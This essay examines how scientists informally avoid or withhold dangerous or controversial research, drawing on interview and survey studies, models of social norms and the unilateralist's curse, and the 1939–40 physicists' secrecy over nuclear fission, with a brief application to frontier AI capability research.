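# How researchers informally avoid dangerous lines of inquiry, and whether that restraint could hold in AI

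## What informal restraint is and how it can fail

Informal restraint in science is the practice of leaving a question unstudied, or a result unpublished, when no law or written rule requires it. Physicists, biologists, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have all practised it. Sociologists use the term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that researchers treat as too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or publish. Written rules prohibit some of it. Researchers avoid the rest informally, which is harder to see because a study that nobody proposes never reaches a committee that could reject it.

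Many countries have laws against cloning a human being, but researchers also avoid some studies that no rule forbids. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011), which draws on interviews with American academics, quotes an addiction researcher who knew of a very effective treatment for cocaine dependence, in which patients receive vouchers for clean urine samples. The researcher's group discussed the idea each time the researcher raised it, but always dropped it as politically impossible. The researcher attributed this judgment to "an intuitive sense" rather than any particular event, and invited the interviewer to picture the story on the front page of the local paper.

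The cloning ban is a formal constraint, a written and enforced limit on research, such as a law, a funding condition or a journal policy. The addiction researcher met an informal constraint, an unwritten limit that works through expected disapproval, lost careers or a researcher's own conscience. In practice the two overlap. American institutions that take federal money are formally required to have an ethics board approve studies on human subjects. But board members rotate and interpret the rules differently, so, as Kempner and colleagues point out, researchers guess what their own board will allow and trim their plans before anyone objects.

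### Avoiding, withholding, pausing

People use "restraint" for three different acts. Avoidance means never pursuing the question, as with the voucher study. Withholding means doing the work and keeping the result back. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, realised this could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to tell no one. A pause, or moratorium, is a declared, usually temporary halt to a stated kind of research. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA work, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, until they could decide together whether it was safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts the 1939 and 1974 episodes.

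These forms of restraint hold up differently under pressure. When a researcher avoids a question, there is no secret to leak, but anyone else who thinks of the question can still pursue it. A researcher who withholds a result can later decide to share it, as Rotblat did with colleagues when war broke out and a German bomb seemed likely. A pause has the great advantage that others can see and join it. Avoidance is mostly silent, so a scientist who quietly drops a project gives nobody else a reason to drop theirs.

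### Why people who prize openness set limits

All of this is in tension with what scientists believe about their work. In the classic account of those beliefs, *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in the sense of common ownership, makes findings the property of the whole community and leaves the discoverer only the credit. Disinterestedness depends less on scientists having pure motives than on colleagues checking their work, which makes honesty in their interest. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement on a claim, even one that other institutions hold sacred, until they have examined it by evidence and logic.

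Two of these norms conflict with restraint. Scepticism leaves little room for avoiding a topic because it is taboo, and common ownership rules out withholding results. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the sharing norm. His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley considered Cavendish a genius but "selfish and anti-social". Merton wrote that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. Scientists also have a personal incentive to publish, because recognition is the only property right a discoverer has and it depends on publication. A scientist who withholds a result gives up that recognition and may see it go to a rival.

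Kempner and colleagues argue that scientists observe limits on what they study because doing so lets them keep working. Researchers enjoy controversy among themselves, since it brings papers, grants and jobs, but controversy with legislators, activists or companies takes up their time and endangers their funding. So they give up one line of inquiry in order to continue with the others. Kempner and colleagues think a public moratorium has a similar use, because it reassures the public that scientists deserve their autonomy and helps to hold off outside regulation.

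If that is right, much informal restraint comes from researchers wanting to avoid trouble for themselves rather than from the danger of the work. The group dropped the voucher study even though it posed no danger to anyone. A hazardous experiment in a field that no journalist or politician watches may meet no resistance.

### How a norm holds and how it unravels

Individual caution turns into something sturdier when it becomes a norm. The philosopher Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by three components:

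- Empirical expectations: people believe that a sufficiently large part of their group conforms.
- Normative expectations: people believe that a sufficiently large part of their group thinks they ought to conform, and may punish them if they do not.
- Conditional preference: people prefer to conform provided that they hold both of these beliefs.

The condition separates a social norm from a moral one. Someone who refuses on principle to build a weapon will refuse whatever others do, but someone following a social norm looks at what others do and treats "nobody else is holding back" as a reasonable excuse. People differ in how many others they need to see complying before they count them as a "sufficiently large part".

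Bicchieri also shows how a norm changes a dilemma, and her game fits two competing laboratories well. Without a norm, each laboratory does best by going ahead while the other holds back, and worst by holding back alone. Both therefore go ahead, though both would have preferred that neither did. If there is a norm, and breaking it brings disapproval, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back, but going ahead is still the best reply to a rival who goes ahead. The game then has two stable outcomes: both hold back, or both go ahead. The laboratories stay in the better one only while each expects the other to hold back.

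A norm that rests on expectations about what others will do can collapse quickly, and a small change in one participant's threshold can prevent the collapse. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows this with a crowd on the edge of a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join in before that person does, the point where the perceived benefits of joining start to exceed the perceived costs. The same model can be applied to ten laboratories that observe a norm against some experiment, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The laboratory with threshold 0 does the experiment regardless and publishes it. The laboratory with threshold 1 has now seen one breach and follows, which makes two, enough for the next, and soon all ten are doing the experiment. If the second laboratory's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the other nine would keep to the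 norm, because one breach would not be enough to move any of them.

The two groups have average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, so a survey of attitudes could hardly distinguish them. In Granovetter's version, with 100 people, the same small change turns a riot of 100 into one person breaking a window. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are disposed to do from what the group did. A norm that has held for thirty years may be robust, or it may not yet have been visibly breached. Visibility matters because a laboratory can react only to a breach it knows about.

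A norm can also be weaker than it looks. Bicchieri describes pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group dislike a norm but each sees the others comply and assumes they approve of it. Learning that others dislike it too may not end the norm, because people must also believe they can abandon it without punishment.

### The arithmetic of a single defector

For some research, restraint fails if even one group breaks it, because once that group publishes a dangerous method, the others can no longer keep it secret by holding back. Suppose *n* groups could do the work, and each independently goes ahead with probability *p* over some period. The chance that all hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

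| Chance that any one group proceeds | 3 groups | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% |

If each group in a field independently has a 5% chance of going ahead with dangerous research, the chance that at least one does is about 14% with three groups and more than 99% with a hundred. To bring the overall risk for a hundred groups down to 5%, each group's chance of going ahead would have to be only about 1 in 2,000.

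That calculation treats restraint as all or nothing, but often the realistic aim is to gain time. Suppose instead that each group has a constant chance of crossing the line at any moment, at an average rate of *r* per year. With *n* groups, the rates add up to *nr*, and the expected wait until someone crosses is 1/(*nr*) years. Five groups at a rate of 0.1 give an expected wait of two years. If all five halve their rate, the wait doubles to four years. If one group stops entirely and the other four continue as before, the wait grows to only two and a half years. Those six months are a modest gain for the group that gave up the work, and partly slowing every group can gain more time than stopping one completely.

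Both formulas assume that groups choose independently, but a shared norm is meant to make them influence each other. In the extreme case, a hundred groups always act together, with a 95% chance that all refrain and a 5% chance that all proceed. The chance of at least one breach is then 5%, compared with 99% if the groups were independent. An average of five groups proceed in both cases, but with the norm the number is always either zero or a hundred. Shared expectations therefore make a first breach much less likely but its consequences worse, which is another form of Granovetter's cascade.

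### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues show that *p* can come from errors of judgement among people who all want the common good, as well as from recklessness or greed. In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of some initiative, such as publishing a risky result. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and each agent acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so that publishing is a mistake, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one publishes is about half, and with ten it is over 80%. The agents' average judgement may be excellent, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions,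 where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one historical case. Only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism until the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was shutting the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake.

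They propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in such a position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They offer three ways to do this.

The most obvious approach is for the parties to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can't do this if they don't know who the others are, and sharing is self-defeating when the information is itself the hazard.

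Each agent can also correct for the curse privately. Before acting, an agent asks what the initiative is probably worth *given that* everyone else has judged it a bad idea. In one version of the model, this raises the estimate an agent needs before acting from 0 to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, argues on related grounds that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculation.

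Their remaining option is for people to keep their own opinion but act according to existing laws and customs, a majority vote, or their best guess at how such a vote would go. They give the 1974 DNA moratorium as an example of a group creating such a procedure for itself. Deferring to national law leaves an obvious gap, because the work can still go ahead in the most permissive country, just as it could otherwise go ahead in the lab of the most optimistic scientist.

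Bostrom and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves, which is that much of what people now count as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have voted down. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, takes this as a concession that history does not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance more easily than failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. Modern science, which rewards originality and priority, may need the opposite push. The reply is reasonable, but it means the case for conformity varies by field, depending on how many people can act, how bad a mistake would be and whether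 anyone could undo it.

### Capability research at the frontier of AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few organisations that train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Others include Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, rather than to make them safer. Researchers look for better network designs, training data and training methods, test them on small models, and apply what works in very large training runs. Those runs need data centres full of specialised chips, which keeps the number of groups at the frontier low. The ideas are easier to copy than the chips, and they spread through papers and through staff who change employers.

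Some of this research is about automating research itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next. They can help by writing code, running experiments or proposing new training methods, and people may still direct much of the work. Many of those who called for a slowdown in 2026 had this loop in mind. It also affects the estimated delay of 1/(*nr*), which is based on a fixed *r*. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, *r* rises over time and the delay is shorter than estimated.

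## What interviews and surveys show about the questions scientists avoid

Most of the evidence about avoided questions comes from asking researchers what they decided not to pursue. The best-known example is an American interview study from 2002 and 2003, which is the source of the story about cocaine vouchers. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) published the first results in *Science*, in a short article also titled *Forbidden Knowledge*, and Kempner and colleagues published the full analysis in 2011.

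The team first planned a survey to measure how often scientists run into forbidden knowledge. They decided it would not work after ten pilot interviews with researchers in fields from psychiatry to physics, because few of them could easily recall a line of research they had decided not to pursue. The team concluded that researchers had "little insight into what they do not do, and why". They switched to conversations of 30 to 45 minutes, nearly all by telephone, in which the interviewer could explain the question and press for examples.

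### Forty-one researchers

For the main study, the team picked six subjects that often deal with controversial topics. They drew names at random from faculty lists at the ten top-ranked American universities in each subject, and found drug and alcohol researchers through a database of federal grants. They approached 95 people, reached 76 and interviewed 41, or 43% of those approached. The interviewees were ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, six neuroscientists, six industrial psychologists (who study people at work) and one computer scientist.

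Nearly half of the 41 interviewees felt constrained by formal controls, such as government regulations and university guidelines. They generally agreed that such controls offer important protections, though several thought the limits on stem-cell research went too far. To the team's surprise, interviewees felt informal constraints more strongly. 42% described how others had targeted their work for censure, and 39% (16 people) said that they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue or publish something because it went against the accepted dogmas of their discipline. The sample is small, and the 39% figure combines interviewees' own choices with those of their colleagues.

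Each interview ended with four statements about scientific freedom. The table combines mild and strong answers and gives numbers of people.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists must seek and report the truth whatever its implications | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| Society has the right to limit what scientists study and how | 15 | 2 | 23 |
| Editors should reject papers whose data came from unethical methods | 4 | 1 | 36 |
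| Editors should reject papers whose results clash with societal norms | 37 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 41 people in the study, 28 thought scientists must report the truth regardless and 23 thought society may limit scientists' research, so at least ten agreed with both. The team wrote in 2005 that it had found no coherent ethos about forbidden knowledge.

Nearly all the researchers objected to an editor rejecting a paper because its result offends people, yet many could describe times when they or their colleagues had dropped work that would have offended their own discipline. An editor who rejects a sound paper has to tell the author, who can complain, but when a researcher drops the idea beforehand, there is no rejection to complain about.

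### How a controversy turns into common sense

Kempner and colleagues trace most of these limits to stories researchers tell each other. One story was about controlled drinking, the idea that some people with alcohol problems can learn to drink moderately instead of quitting. A drug and alcohol researcher described a colleague who had state funding to study it. When the state's council on drug and alcohol abuse found out what the money was for, the state withdrew it, and the colleague "just totally got out of the field".

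The controversy became a cautionary tale when others repeated it, as this researcher did to the interviewer. The researcher also told of a member of Congress who held up the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, until the agency agreed not to fund a study of marijuana and sexual behaviour. Among the famous tales, interviewees often cited Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, Laud Humphreys's study of anonymous sex in a public toilet, and *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and class that also discussed race. Methods courses now teach some of these cases as lessons in what not to do. Other tales circulate only within one department or a narrow field, but interviewees described them as equally powerful. One interviewee told of a colleague's graduate student who lost a job offer when the employer learned that the student had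 worked on a study of race and intelligence.

People who hear these stories start to expect the same treatment. Interviewees mentioned fear of sanction more than any other constraint, and many of them had never experienced what they feared. A microbiologist who wanted to "lunatic-proof my life as much as possible" avoided working with primates because of animal rights activists, but had never received a threatening letter. Others studied yeast or mice instead of dogs for the same reason.

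Researchers may go further and drop or change a study. One psychologist had run an anonymous survey of people with HIV, some of whom reported unsafe sex. An activist accused the psychologist of "murderous behavior", because anonymity made it impossible to identify and stop those people, and wrote to the university and the local police. The university and police both backed the psychologist, who nevertheless became more inclined to ask about incidents in the past five years than about the current semester, since a recent incident might have to be reported. Questions about the longer period reveal less about what people are doing now.

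Eventually the limit feels like common sense, and researchers no longer need the story behind it. The researcher who gave up on vouchers could not name any event that led to the decision. A microbiologist said that "nobody in their right mind" would apply for a grant on the genetics of race. Researchers were actively studying the subject by 2011, and Kempner and colleagues cite the remark to show that scientists can misjudge what their discipline forbids. This can happen with any unwritten limit, because people who avoid a topic are less likely to notice that others have returned to it.

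### When politicians attacked the grants

A political row in 2003 let Kempner study many researchers who had been through the same controversy. In July, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour, and his proposal lost by two votes in the House. In October, after a hearing about ten grants, a congressional staff member sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of them working on sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later claimed to have written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, found them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

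*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) draws on interviews with 30 of the researchers two to three years later, followed by a survey of all 162 people named in the affair, 82 of whom replied. Of those who replied, 51% had removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications, often on the advice of NIH staff. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". For 24%, the changes went beyond wording: 7% reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four people changed their careers, two by moving to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one by leaving the country and one by leaving academic research.

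Most respondents (71%) agreed that the affair had created a chilling effect, but only 34% thought it had made them less likely to get NIH money. Kempner attributes the gap to self-censorship, since researchers who had made their applications look safe could feel confident about them. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again. They preferred a politically acceptable project with federal money to a riskier one without it, because only federal grants could pay for studies on the scale they wanted.

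About 10% said the attack had instead strengthened their commitment to finish and publicise the work, and several called their place on the list a "badge of honor". But these researchers censored themselves too. The study found no difference in tenure or seniority between those who felt emboldened and the rest, although the sample may have been too small to show one.

Kempner did not claim to prove that the controversy caused these changes. Respondents were recalling events from years earlier, and the survey had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were keen to talk, so the percentages could be too low or too high.

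Events since 2024 have allowed better comparisons. In early 2025, staff at the National Science Foundation, another federal funder, screened active grants against a list of flagged words. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compares economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money with those at universities that depend on it less. Economists at the more dependent universities cut back on flagged words in sensitive contexts, such as papers about gender or race, but not overall. They did so even in research that acknowledged no federal funding, which points to self-censorship. How much the research itself changed is less clear, because most estimates from the papers' full text are imprecise.

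Medical researchers seem to have cut words about diversity from their grants before anyone ordered them to. BMJ Group describes an analysis of 17,701 NIH grants in which these words became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025. The steepest fall, 51%, came between October and November 2024, around the presidential election and before the new administration took office. In 1,967 grants that had abstracts from both 2024 and 2025, diversity words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. These data are observational and could have other explanations, but the timing is consistent with researchers acting in anticipation.

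Rewording protects a project only while critics rely on keyword searches to find it. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) points out that in 2025 the NIH itself asked for changes, and that it terminated some awards as well as editing others. Changing the vocabulary will not satisfy critics who object to the people a study is about. Rewording also makes changes in funding harder to detect. So many researchers removed the obvious keywords after 2003 that Kempner could not use a keyword search to check whether the NIH had funded fewer studies of sexuality.

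Researchers who withdraw from a topic may come back. All the interviewees in *Public backlash against science communicators* (2026) reported cases or suspicions of scientists censoring themselves after public hostility. Some described complete withdrawal from a contested research topic, but they rarely described it as permanent, and several had seen scientists return.

### Restraint on behalf of other people

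Those studies mostly concern researchers protecting their own work. Scientists also try to restrain each other, often for less selfish reasons. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality, and say that scientists themselves are often behind it. Some want to protect their own reputations, while others want to protect a colleague or student from a damaging controversy, or vulnerable groups from a finding that people might use against them.

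In a national survey of American faculty, 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, but that figure is weak evidence about abandoned research because it covers so many settings. The evidence on motives is more direct. Clark and colleagues looked at 64 cases in which scholars had targeted a peer for their scholarship, and nearly all involved concerns about harm.

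When the economist Roland Fryer found no racial differences among the victims of police shootings, colleagues took him aside and said, "Don't publish this. You'll ruin your career." He published it anyway. Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) cite the case in *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, responding to the two critics' argument that censorship would be unnecessary if researchers involved the communities they study. They point out that Fryer, a Black scholar from an impoverished community, still faced pressure not to publish. Darlow and Gray also complained that one of the surveys in the 2023 paper, of academics in New Zealand, had a very low response rate. Clark and colleagues agreed that its figures could be too high or too low. The main disagreement remained unresolved because nobody had measured the harms and benefits of censorship or of the alternatives.

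For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions psychologists treat as taboo. They then invited 4,603 professors to rate ten of these conclusions, and 470 answered at least some questions. The ten included the claims that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution, that transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence, and that academia discriminates against Black people. For each claim, professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true or false, how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting, and how much scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

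For every claim, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Young (2024) cautions in *Self-censorship, controversy and taboo in psychological science* that some of these ratings may reflect opinion more than expertise. Average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50, while the average wish to discourage research ranged from 6 to 23. Professors mainly feared attacks on social media (an average of 64) and ostracism by peers (55), and were much less worried about losing their jobs (18). Self-censorship averaged 40.0 among professors with tenure, which makes them hard to dismiss, and 40.6 among those without it. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure made almost no difference because it offers no protection against ostracism.

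The same professors expressed little support for the punishments they feared. Out of 100, their average support was 15 for ostracising a scholar who published a highly taboo conclusion, 6 for firing one, and 93 for ordinary scientific criticism. One explanation is that professors overestimate how many colleagues approve of the punishments, an error known as pluralistic ignorance. But the fear may also be reasonable, because a small hostile minority can seriously damage a career. About 90% of those invited did not reply, so the survey could have missed many of the people who would punish a colleague.

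### Does the restraint follow the harm?

Much of this evidence supports the suspicion that researchers hold back more to avoid trouble than because the work is dangerous. The drug and alcohol researchers thought that harm reduction, which includes needle exchanges and free condoms, was ethical and effective, but said that political opposition had put much of the research on it out of reach. After 2003, researchers avoided studying condom use, emergency contraception and childhood sexual abuse, although the NIH had just found every grant on the list sound. Avoiding such research may itself have harmed people, because doctors and officials went without the results.

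A critic's influence also depended more on leverage than on the strength of the objection. A study needs money, people to study, and colleagues who will cite it. Kempner and colleagues argue that researchers can dismiss a large protest that threatens none of these, but may give way to a single activist who can disrupt the work. Companies have this leverage when researchers need access to their employees. One industrial psychologist's student wanted to study the conditions that lead to sexual harassment at work, but had to change her thesis topic because too few companies would let her ask about it. The companies probably feared creating legal evidence against themselves.

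Other interviews fit this reading less well, because they involved possible harm to someone other than the researcher. Several social scientists said they would not look for biological causes of social inequality because of what others might do with the results. A neuroscientist said that people who study sexual orientation worry about providing "ammunition" to centres that treat homosexuality as a disease. Another neuroscientist credited animal rights activists with making researchers more careful about how they treat animals. A microbiologist said that everyone in the field knows not to make a more virulent pathogen.

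Researchers have seldom checked whether such fears are accurate. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), Clark said that avoiding research for fear of causing harm could be laudable, but that scientists do not know whether their predictions are right. Some of Clark's co-authors thought that censoring science was probably never best for society, while others thought it sometimes was. In their joint paper, they accept that it may be reasonable to weigh harms before publishing when the danger is extreme and demonstrable, such as a greater risk of nuclear war or a pandemic. For controversial research in general, they propose forecasting tournaments, in which scientists predict the harm a finding will do and others later compare the predictions with what happened.

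The survey of psychologists suggests how self-protection and concern for others can combine to produce restraint. For nine of the ten claims, professors who believed the claim were more reluctant to share their views. (The exception was the claim about discrimination against Black people in academia, where those who doubted it were more reluctant.) Professors who wanted to discourage research on a claim tended to think it false, though that link was weaker. So even a scientist who keeps quiet only to protect a career may be responding to objections from colleagues who think the research could harm a vulnerable group.

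Self-interest is therefore less of a defect than it first appears. Fear for one's reputation can restrain dangerous work if colleagues understand the danger and disapprove of the work that creates it. That restraint fails when critics misjudge the harm or object for some other reason. The voucher researcher, for example, feared a headline from which readers could not have learned whether the treatment hurt anyone.

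The design of the interviews also limits how much they support the pessimistic reading. Kempner told interviewees that forbidden knowledge meant knowledge "too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce", which left out danger, although the published definition includes it. The team had also chosen most of its fields for their links to social or political controversy. People asked about taboos in a controversial field will naturally talk about scandals. The interviews are good evidence that much restraint has little to do with danger, but they do little to show that danger seldom restrains anyone.

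### Who gets to decide

Deborah Johnson, an ethicist who had written about forbidden knowledge before these interviews, thinks the discussion should start with who chooses the directions of research and how they do it. The usual starting question, whether some knowledge should be forbidden, makes sense only if someone can know in advance what the knowledge will do, and people always decide with partial information. A ban also wouldn't interrupt a neutral course, because funders and scientists already choose some questions over others based on interests and values. Johnson expects questions about limits to become easier once it is settled who makes those choices and how.

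The interviews and the grants affair support this, because those who in practice decided what went unstudied included a state drug council, an activist with a grievance, companies worried about lawsuits, and the lobbyists behind a list that reached the NIH by mistake. None of them was responsible for weighing the research's value against its possible harm. Many interviewees wanted scientists to make such decisions instead of politicians. Darlow and Gray wanted the communities under study to take part in the research. In CBS News' *Scientific Method*, a report on the interviews, Johnson defended self-regulation up to a point, saying that a profession needs norms and standards but that its members should not have to fear repercussions for work they think is legitimate.

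Johnson's approach suits choices among ordinary research topics, where a mistaken decision to go ahead can usually be corrected. It helps less with a result that could not be taken back once published, because even a committee that represented the people affected well would still have to decide whether to forbid that result.

### What the interviews could not reach

All the interview and survey evidence depends on people noticing what they left undone and being willing to say so. Kempner and colleagues accept that their method cannot detect "unknown unknowns", questions that never occur to researchers because their training makes some ideas seem natural and others unthinkable. The method would also miss ideas that people rejected so quickly they forgot them, which may be why the pilot interviewees reported so little.

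The team also deliberately chose successful academics, who had learned to handle the politics of research, including what not to do. Someone whose career had ended over a controversial study would not have been on a faculty list, and neither would a student who gave up on research after a warning. Kempner, Perlis and Merz warn that their percentages do not apply to scientists in general. Even in a random sample of 41 people, a figure of 39% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

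The team included computer science in the study because subjects such as encryption matter to national security, but they interviewed only one computer scientist. Their figures therefore do not measure how often people who build AI systems avoid a question.

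## Physicists and the secrecy over nuclear fission

Most of the researchers Kempner interviewed were afraid of scandal. In 1939, by contrast, a few physicists tried to stop publication in their field because they feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb. Their first attempt failed within weeks. The second, in 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, kept almost all American work on nuclear fission out of print.

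### Szilard's proposal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the persecution of Jews in Germany, began worrying about nuclear explosives in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a Secret*, reconstructed the story from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that results in the dangerous area should go only to nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists correctly thought that the version of the chain reaction he had in mind was unworkable. He had also patented it, which made them suspect that he wanted money. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

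News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Nobody yet knew whether fission released enough. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was unlikely and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

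On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris included Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. Szilard warned of bombs in the hands of "certain governments" and promised to cable if scientists in New York agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned working on fission, but not secrecy. When no cable came, the Paris team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in mid-March it reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

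The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the crucial number of neutrons released by each fission was still unpublished. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because Columbia could read the French results but the French could not read Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist who oversaw the group.

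While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends recruited others. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a plan to his close friend Halban. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists quickly promised support. A Washington group also studying neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold future papers, and the organisers brought in John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but agreed to take part.

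### Why Paris published

Joliot's team discussed the cable at length. By Weart's account, Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power was much closer. Developing nuclear power would take money, which would be harder to raise if someone else published first. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees with loose ties to Columbia, though Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact more plausible. Even if everyone complied, manuscripts passing between four countries could still reach Germany.

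Science Service, which supplied science stories to American newspapers, made things worse by wrongly reporting that the French had merely confirmed a result the Washington group announced in February. The neutrons in the Washington result were a side effect that posed no danger. Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and cited the press report. Szilard replied the next day that the Washington work was harmless and that the group had promised to cooperate. Joliot sent his last cable on 6 or 7 April, saying that the French would publish. Pegram then concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers.

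The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart's longer list of reasons is more believable because he had the French side's papers and recollections.

Joliot thought holding back made sense only if others did the same, as in Bicchieri's account of norms. The French believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. So only the French and Columbia needed to agree, and Columbia's papers were already being held back from print.

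On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris team's estimate of the number of neutrons, which was somewhat too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and a British physicist decided to warn the government in London. According to Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German scholars met on 29 April to set up the Uranium Club. It had little government support until the army took over in September. The paper clearly prompted those letters, but it is less clear how much time silence would have gained, because chemists in Germany had discovered fission and physicists there could have counted the neutrons themselves.

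### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard urged the US government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had made their names. The only answer he got came in late April 1940, when an admiral observing the committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

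Szilard was already doing this one paper at a time. In February he had asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper on nuclear reactors, and in April a Columbia graduate student, Herbert Anderson, agreed to hold back his thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which affected whether graphite, a form of carbon, would be useful in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi "really lost his temper", but Pegram eventually made the same request and Fermi complied. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a speculative paper on atomic energy. Szilard persuaded him to delay it, partly by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way.

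This approach could not work when an author saw nothing to worry about. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, an element heavier than uranium. Their result supported the first step of Turner's unpublished argument, but they had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument over secrecy.

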